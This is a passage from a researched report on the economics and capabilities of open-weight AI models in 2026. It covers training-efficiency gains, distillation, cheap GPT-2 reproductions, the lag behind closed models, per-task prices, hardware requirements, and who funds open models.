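DeepMind's scaling rule accounts for a modest share of the progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that switching to it from OpenAI's rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. That is equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress at the rate they estimated.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to divide up the gain between 2012 and 2023, which the 2024 estimate put at 22,000-fold. They trained small models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements overlap, so combining them all cut compute by a factor of 7.9 from the oldest design, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate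 gains.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the attention-based design behind every model discussed so far. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time while keeping a running summary. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for 2023, gave the following division.

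| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From OpenAI's ratio to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is 6.5-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest better text, better tokenizers and many small changes as possible causes. The 352 is the least reliable number in the table because it is extrapolated far beyond the models the team trained. The 3.7 is calculated as if developers had followed OpenAI's rule, but GPT-3 and its successors were smaller than the rule advised, so the saving in practice was probably a little less.

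A developer can also gain only once from improving the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Other changes have made training cheaper since 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues cite rough estimates of their effects from other research. Switching between most older web datasets changes the compute needed by less than a factor of three, though one newer dataset reportedly cuts it tenfold. Training a model to reason at length improves it about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would, but makes each answer more expensive.

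Small trainers gain less from these advances than large ones. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the extrapolated gain over the decade is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOPs and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A method like that can look useless to a university group that tests it on a small model.

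The yearly rates are a poor guide for small budgets because neither comes from runs of that size. Training a model to match the largest Cerebras-GPT originally cost $44,000 in chip time. It would now cost about $900 if the cost had halved every 8 months, or about $50 if it had fallen sixfold a year.

### Distillation

A developer can also get capability cheaply by training its model on the output of a stronger one, as DeepMind did on a small scale with Gopher. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. Its loss for each token is

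−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ the student's. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been nearly as good, so the student learns more from each token.

Training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities. A developer using an open-weight teacher has them in full, but a customer of a closed model usually gets only text. In that case, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student on them like any other text. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the answer.

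Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87, according to Fortune (2026). At those prices, a developer would pay $150,000 for a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each from K3, or $8,700 from DeepSeek V4. One training pass over those 10 billion tokens would take 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs for a model with 37 billion active parameters, or about $4,200 in chip rental. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 would cost $7.3 million at the same rental price.

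The student needs that pre-training first because distillation only teaches it how the teacher responds to the kinds of prompts the developer chose, such as mathematics problems. The student does not receive the teacher's parameters or any facts missing from the collected answers, and a small student lacks the capacity to do everything a large teacher can. DeepSeek distilled its own models in this order. It used 2.7 million chip-hours to pre-train on ordinary text, then 5,000 for post-training, part of which transferred R1's habit of checking its own work.

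Distilling from an open-weight model is normal practice, and American developers now do it with Chinese models. Fortune reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. Closed developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their output. According to the article on longform.social, Anthropic has publicly named MiniMax in connection with threats to its intellectual property, and Google has also voiced concerns.

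Researchers disagree about how much open developers rely on such copying. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a closed laboratory pulls ahead and the others work out what it did and catch up. It names distillation as one reason that nothing stays secret for long. Epoch AI published a more skeptical view, noting that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, which they would hardly do if they could simply copy the results. Large laboratories can also copy small ones, most easily when the small ones publish their models.

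The two accounts are compatible. A developer can avoid much of the work of writing training examples by copying answers, but it still has to work out how to train a model with trillions of parameters on the chips it has. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply scale up compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency instead. Outsiders can do little to check how much copying and research each contributed, because few open-weight developers publish their post-training data.

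### Reproducing GPT-2 for less than $100

At the smallest scale, training costs have fallen enough that a hobbyist can afford to reproduce an old model. The usual target is GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI completed in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that it cost about $43,000 to train. His own reproductions show how the cost has fallen since then.

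| Date | Project | H100 chip-hours | Cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | llm.c | 192 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | about 96 | about $300 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | about 24 | about $73 |

The llm.c run rebuilt a model of GPT-2's size, while nanochat aims to match GPT-2's average score on 22 language tests with a model of whatever size works best. The comparison is therefore loose, but an eightfold fall in cost over 18 months is about fourfold a year, which lies between the two estimates by Epoch AI's researchers. Much of the fall came from filtered educational web pages and Muon, a newer training algorithm. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 24 chip-hours is 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a little over half of what Cerebras used to train its 590-million-parameter model in 2023.

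Nanochat's code covers the whole process, from splitting text into tokens to running a chat window, and the October version could produce a simple conversational model for about $100. The model writes fluent sentences but makes many factual errors. Nanochat is mainly useful to students and to researchers who want to change one part of the recipe and see the effect the same afternoon.

The public contest modded-nanogpt, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, measures progress on a smaller target. Contestants train on eight H100s until the model reaches the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reproduction on a fixed collection of web text. The starting recipe took 45 minutes in 2024, and by 2025 the record was under 3 minutes, or about a dollar of chip time. This gain is larger than the one Gundlach and colleagues found from all their changes to small models, and it shows that small runs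 can still improve quickly when many people work on them. However, part of the speedup comes from faster software, and contestants tune every setting to that one target, so some of the gain may not carry over to other models.

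## How far open models trail closed ones in late 2026, and what they cost to use

Cheaper training helps people outside the largest laboratories only if the resulting models are good enough to use instead of closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight release since May 2024 and counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model had scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis built to compare models from different years on one scale.

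| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on December 3, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

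The lag depends on the date used to measure it. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released the weights on November 4. Counting to the earlier date gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, about 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no better open model had appeared in between, the lag would have climbed to about 195 days and averaged about 145. The lag is therefore shortest on release days, and an average over all days will be higher.

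### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, and Mozilla (the non-profit behind Firefox) also measured the lag in 2026, as did the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*.

| Measurement | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
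| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), September | Length of tasks that models complete | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Their own selection for each period | 4.8 and 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Using an index that combines scores from many tests, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months between January 1 and May 28. For each day in that period, the team took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples, which is a lenient standard. When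 Epoch AI required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Mozilla used METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. The horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has an interest in finding a small gap, though its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

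Such trend lines have a poor record. In mid-2026, the AI company Doubleword published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, which extended a line fitted to the lag on one index until it reached zero around that date. The prediction was half a joke, and Doubleword then repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks because one index gives an incomplete picture. On December 3, Raschka measured the lag at 93 days.

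Cloutier and colleagues argue that each benchmark is useful only for a period, until developers master it. They divided the history of language models into three periods, picked leading models and popular tests for each, and timed how long open models took to beat the closed ones. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They report that the catch-up time halved with each period.

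This method measures how long open models take to catch up with a particular closed model, but closed laboratories release newer models in the meantime. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5. The halving is also based on only three periods and depends on which models the team chose. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a financial model of the AI industry, which the article advertises, but that interest doesn't obviously favor either answer.

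An open model can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2, the best open model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60, nine points higher.

### Public and private tests

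Model developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, or fail to remove its questions from their training text. Private tests make both less likely. *How far behind are open models* collected results from 17 tests and set thresholds on each, usually every 5 percentage points. It then measured how long after a closed model first crossed a threshold an open model did the same, which gave about 110 measurements. The lag on private tests was nearly twice as long as on public ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which contradicts the steady halving reported by SemiAnalysis.

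Some of the gap on private tests may come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through other hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. This problem was common enough that Artificial Analysis started an index in August of how much accuracy each host preserves. Closed models may also have had an advantage on two of the private tests, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI questions pass through the closed companies' servers during testing. Few tests cover every model, so the LessWrong team had to judge which thresholds to count, and it left most of those judgments to Claude Opus 4.7.

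In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 percent of the score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version and 46 on the new one, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on both. Kimi's weights were not yet public, and the best models available to download scored 32, as 杨 (2026) reported for a Chinese news site in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new version also gives more weight to long agent tasks, which take many steps with software tools, so the private questions and hidden answers explain only part of the change in scores.

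Amazon's launch figures for Ergo help separate the two effects. Amazon (2026) ran Ergo and rival models on public coding tests and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | GPT-5.5 (closed, April) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
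| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 9.3 | 62.3 |
| Software tasks (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 60.1 |

The open models have caught up on DeepSWE, but they are 20 to 41 points behind Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private software tasks. GLM 5.3 equals GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE and trails it by 11 points on Amazon's tasks. The gap is also about 30 points on FrontierSWE v2, which is public, so a test's difficulty matters as well as its secrecy, and an index full of easier tests will make the lag look short. Amazon wrote the private tasks, and its model Ergo came first among open models on them, so the ranking of Ergo above Kimi is less reliable than the gap between Ergo and its closed competitors.

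The lag also varies by skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement, shows Kimi K3.1 Pro almost level with Opus 5.5 at working in a computer terminal (65.7 percent against 66.4) but far behind on difficult academic questions (39.4 against 65.8). In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, the lag is six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for a visual reasoning test on furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

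All of these figures compare public releases, and closed laboratories often hold models back. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Measured from that date, Ergo's lag would be 289 days instead of 175. Open developers also need time between training and release, which offsets part of the difference. Such delays also happened earlier, when OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

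Benchmarks don't measure everything users notice. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own combination of tests, yet the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They credit the software Anthropic built around Fable, and also doubt that benchmarks represent real work well.

### Price per token and price per task

Most people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which charges by the token as sellers of closed models do. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison pointed out that OpenAI charges the same for its closed GPT-6.1 Sol and that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. Amazon charges $1 and $3 for Ergo, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026).

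Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a lower list price does not guarantee a lower bill. Moonshot charged a third less per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for K3, but on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task and K3 cost $2.00. K3.1 Pro therefore used about 1.6 times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models.

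Ergo shows the same effect. Its input tokens cost half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro's and its output tokens less than a third. But on Amazon's software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task, only 11 percent less than Kimi's $1.58. If Amazon used list prices and the two models reused stored input equally often, Ergo needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many tokens. It still finished sooner, in 14.3 minutes against 21.7, because Amazon's chips generate its tokens quickly. Speed matters when someone is waiting, and Artificial Analysis found in July that Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 on long office tasks.

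For much of 2026, open models were nevertheless often the best buy. In April, Artificial Analysis found that three of them, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, came close to the leading closed models at between a half and a sixth of the price. In July, Artificial Analysis measured these costs per task:

| Model | Access | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |
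| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 at half the cost. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model at the time, cost $2.75 per task, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Shortly afterward, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash that cost about $0.028 per task, and Willison thought it might be the best value available. Models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, though several of them were also open. But DeepSeek raised its list prices on August 16, making output 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive, according to Mozilla.

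By the end of October, closed models had regained ground and offered the best value at most budgets, according to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). Village sells data and software, and the article partly advertises them. Village estimated each model's ability and cost per task, then found the best model affordable at each of 201 budgets, from 1 percent to three times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5. An open-weight model was the best choice at 41 percent of the budgets in June and at 3 percent on October 31.

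The budgets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so 41 percent of them covers about a tenfold range of prices, while 3 percent covers a range whose top is only 19 percent above its bottom. Village attributes most of the change to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. Village suggests that closed laboratories can distill their strongest models into cheap ones within weeks, while open developers have to start from weaker models of their own.

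Independent results support Village at the upper end of the market. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list price as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it scored 55 on the new Artificial Analysis index and Kimi scored 46. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3*, the closed Grok 4.6 ties with Kimi K3 only on its high setting, which uses more computation. Its cheapest setting costs $0.48 per task against $2.00 for Kimi, but those prices don't compare the models at equal scores. Artificial Analysis is not entirely independent of the companies it rates, since it worked with Nvidia on the launch evaluation of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

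Among cheap models, the gap is less clear. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Village lists among the models that displaced open ones, scored 36 on the new index, four points above the best open weights available at the time. But 杨 reported that the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code by whether a project's maintainer would accept it, while GPT-6 Luna scored 25.2 percent. Someone who mainly needs code might still choose the open model.

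The 3 percent depends on the range of budgets and the date of the snapshot. When Village widened the budgets to run from 0.3 percent to ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share rose to 16 percent, because tiny open models do best at the lowest budgets. The share rose from 7 percent to 52 percent in the third quarter of 2025 after a single DeepSeek release, then fell to 30 percent the following quarter. After Village took its snapshot, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon released Ergo. Village's costs are for hosted services and do not apply to people who run a model on their own machines.

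### The hardware needed to run the weights

To run a model at a useful speed, a chip has to keep all the parameters in fast memory. Users can round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, with little loss of accuracy if they do it carefully. A trillion parameters then take 500 GB, though real files are somewhat larger. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, takes 594 GB, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. Moonshot simulated 4-bit arithmetic while fine-tuning the model so that rounding would reduce its accuracy less.

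An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight, or 640 GB in total. The table gives the memory for the parameters alone and the rent at the lower October price of $2.74 per chip-hour.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | One server | $16,000 |
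| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | One server, with little room to spare | $16,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Two servers | $32,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.78 trillion | 1,390 GB | Three servers | $48,000 |

A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can take many gigabytes for long documents. Amazon's Ergo may be harder to run than its size suggests. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that Amazon optimized the model for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first.

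*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that Kimi K3, the base of K3.1 Pro, has 104 billion active parameters. The chips therefore read about 52 GB of parameters for each token but have to store all 1,390 GB. The active count is about twice the outside estimate used earlier for K3's training cost, so on the same assumptions that cost rises from $17 million to about $36 million.

Renting three servers saves money only for a heavy user. For $48,000 a month, a customer could buy 4.8 billion output tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, ignoring the smaller charge for input. The model generates that many tokens in 32 runs of the full Artificial Analysis index. A company with less work than this pays less by buying tokens, though it may still choose to run the model itself if it has to keep its data on its own premises or wants to modify the model. The largest open models mostly run at hosting companies, large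 businesses and well-funded laboratories, and everyone else rents access to them. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other problem, while 17 percent said the models were not good enough.

A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a good laptop or a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and running it there costs only electricity. Its speed is limited because a dense model has to read all its parameters for every token. A laptop that moves 100 GB per second from memory can write at most about seven tokens per second at 4 bits. That is fast enough to read along with, but a model that reasons through 10,000 tokens before answering would take more than 20 minutes. A graphics card with ten times the memory speed would take a little over two minutes.

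Small models are also less capable, though the gap is smaller than their size suggests, partly because developers train them far past the compute-optimal point. In September, Mozilla compared the best models each class of hardware could run. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best model for a single server was 10 points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

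A model a year behind can still be useful to someone who checks its work. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* who pays for Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B for programming instead. The smaller model automates much of the boring work but needs close supervision, so the commenter still understands the code.

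## Who pays for open models, who can train them, and what governments do about it

Training a model of a given quality costs less every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that this does not necessarily let small developers catch up with large ones, because the largest spenders benefit from the same improvements.

In their model, money buys computation and computation buys performance:

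b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the number of FLOPs it buys, and p is directly measurable performance, such as loss. f_h improves as chips get cheaper, and f_a improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given investment buys, which they call the performance effect. As an example of falling cost, they cite training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

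Suppose a university group can spend $50,000 on a training run, a small company $5 million and a leading laboratory $500 million. At the chip speed and lower rental price assumed earlier, a dollar buys about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Suppose also that better chips and algorithms together make each dollar ten times as productive every two years. The table gives each trainer's effective compute, meaning the FLOPs needed to get the same result with year-0 methods. The loss that Cerebras's scaling law predicts is in parentheses.

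| Trainer | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group, $50,000 | 2.6 × 10²² (1.57) | 2.6 × 10²³ (1.40) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (1.26) |
| Small company, $5 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (1.26) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ (1.15) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ (1.05) |
| Leading laboratory, $500 million | 2.6 × 10²⁶ (1.05) | 2.6 × 10²⁷ (0.96) | 2.6 × 10²⁸ (0.89) |

In year 4 the company reaches the laboratory's year 0 loss, and the university group reaches the company's year 0 loss. By then the laboratory's loss has fallen to 0.89. Most of these values lie far beyond the range of the models that Cerebras trained, so they only illustrate how the mechanism works.

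The company stays four years behind the laboratory, but the gap in loss shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16 because each further gain takes more compute than the last. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their entire advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer brings any useful improvement. But in securities trading or litigation, having a slightly better model may still bring most of the reward.

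Leaders can also raise their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the laboratory in the table had increased its budget tenfold by year 4, the company would need six more years to match it instead of four.

### What has happened since 2023

The access effect is easy to see. Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 cut the cost of training it from about $43,000 to $73. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o with a third of 10²⁵ training FLOPs, while the original GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵. The largest training runs have also kept growing, but the strongest open models have stayed closer behind closed ones than the theory suggests.

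In the model, a trainer with a budget R times smaller lags by ln R / ln g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. Outsiders guess that Anthropic's leading 2026 models took 7 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and Kimi K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ if it trained on 30 trillion tokens. Anthropic would then have used 4 to 16 times as much compute. The formula gives a lag of 9 to 19 months if efficiency improves sixfold each year, and 16 to 32 months if it improves 2.8-fold. But most measurements in 2026 put the lag between two and ten months.

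The compute figures are partly guesswork, so the comparison is loose. Still, a shorter lag makes sense, because the basic model assumes that developers learn nothing from models they did not train, and distillation and published methods both break that assumption. Pilz and colleagues had expected secret algorithms to widen the leaders' advantage, and for small trainers they may have done so. The developers now close to the frontier, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, can pay for training runs costing millions of dollars. University groups cannot afford such runs, so they get strong models mainly by downloading them.

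### Why companies give models away

Open models earn little money directly. Mozilla estimates that they handle roughly a third of AI use and earn 4 percent of the revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same use. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since people who run a model on their own chips pay its maker nothing. Most of the money for large open models therefore has to come from companies that profit in other ways.

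Chip makers have the simplest motive for supporting open models, because every company that runs one itself needs chips. When Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, Dey and colleagues wrote that spreading access to large models required both better training machines and more open models, and offered the machines for rent in the same announcement. Nvidia supports open models on a larger scale, and sells most of its chips to buyers other than the models' makers. It develops the Nemotron models and has invested about $800 million in the American start-up Reflection AI, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026, with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

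Lambert applies a phrase from the software business, "commoditize their complements," to companies with large consumer products. A company gains when something its customers need alongside its product becomes cheap. Meta earns its money from advertising in its apps, so it loses little by giving away a model, and doing so weakens rivals that depend on selling theirs.

This motive can change quickly. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023 and kept publishing weights for almost three years. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Fortune (2026) described as primarily an in-house tool that ran Meta's own assistant. Four months later Meta reversed course, releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). In an accompanying essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of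 companies should not control powerful AI and asked Washington to support American open models.

Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interprets the release as a way to reach users on hardware that Meta does not control. This analyst's interpretation fits a 30-billion-parameter model designed for other companies' laptops. Meta is almost certainly the major American laboratory that Mozilla reported had returned to open weights that summer. By October, Lambert's list of licenses included Meta's license for Muse Spark Open, which requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million.

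OpenAI has also become both more and less open. It described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, and in August 2025 released gpt-oss, an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 license, while keeping its main models closed. When a company stops releasing open models, users can keep the copies they have but get no updates, which matters a good deal when a model falls a generation behind within a year.

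Chinese laboratories published most of the strongest open weights of 2026. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and its users are probably more inclined than most to switch models. Moonshot's conduct suggests how such a company hopes to recover its costs. It sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, and its license for K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate with it. Free weights spread the model and the company's name, while the company earns revenue from its paid service, which serves users who lack the three servers of chips needed to run the model themselves.

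### Training without a commercial sponsor

Researchers can't learn how a model was built just by downloading it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades openness by degree, notes that Meta published little of Llama except the weights. It rates the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, as much more open.

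Ai2 publishes OLMo's training text and code, along with copies of the model saved at different points in training. Researchers needed those copies to find that very long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune, and nobody outside Meta could have run the same experiment on Llama 3.

Switzerland's Apertus is a public counterpart. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025 in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, using the public Alps supercomputer, and published the weights, data and training code. The formula 6ND and the rental price used throughout give rough costs.

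| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOPs | Rent at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | $34,000 |
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | up to 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |

These are market prices for one successful run, and the Swiss team did not pay them because it used a machine the state already owned. DeepSeek's actual chip-hours would cost $7.3 million, since its chips ran a little slower than the table assumes. Apertus took nearly twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so a small country can afford a final run of that size. Public projects have more trouble getting compute for the experiments that come first, which cost commercial laboratories several times as much as the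 final run. A consortium that receives one large allocation has to choose its recipe early, without knowing whether it will work.

BLOOM shows how a publicly funded model can end up too large for its compute budget. Hundreds of volunteer researchers trained the 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer in 2022, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. They used about 350 billion tokens, or two per parameter, because they had settled the design before DeepMind published its recommended ratio of about 20. At that ratio, the same compute would have suited a model with about 55 billion parameters, which would have needed less than a third of the memory to run.

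Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publishes its experiments while they are running, including the ones that fail. Other teams can see which ideas did not work, which they could never learn from a finished model. Google lent the project many chips. Nvidia backs Ai2, and in August 2025 it committed $77 million to Ai2's open models for science, while the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million. The total of $152 million is less than 4 percent of what Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025 alone.

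Few teams train large models entirely without commercial help, but a non-profit with a grant from a chip maker can still publish its data. Public teams remain far from the frontier and mainly contribute evidence about how training works. A group with $50,000 can still train a small model for a neglected language or subject, and an open recipe saves it part of the cost of experimenting.

### Access and control

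Events in 2026 gave companies outside the leading laboratories practical reasons to want their own weights. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A customer running a model from downloaded weights would have kept access to it.

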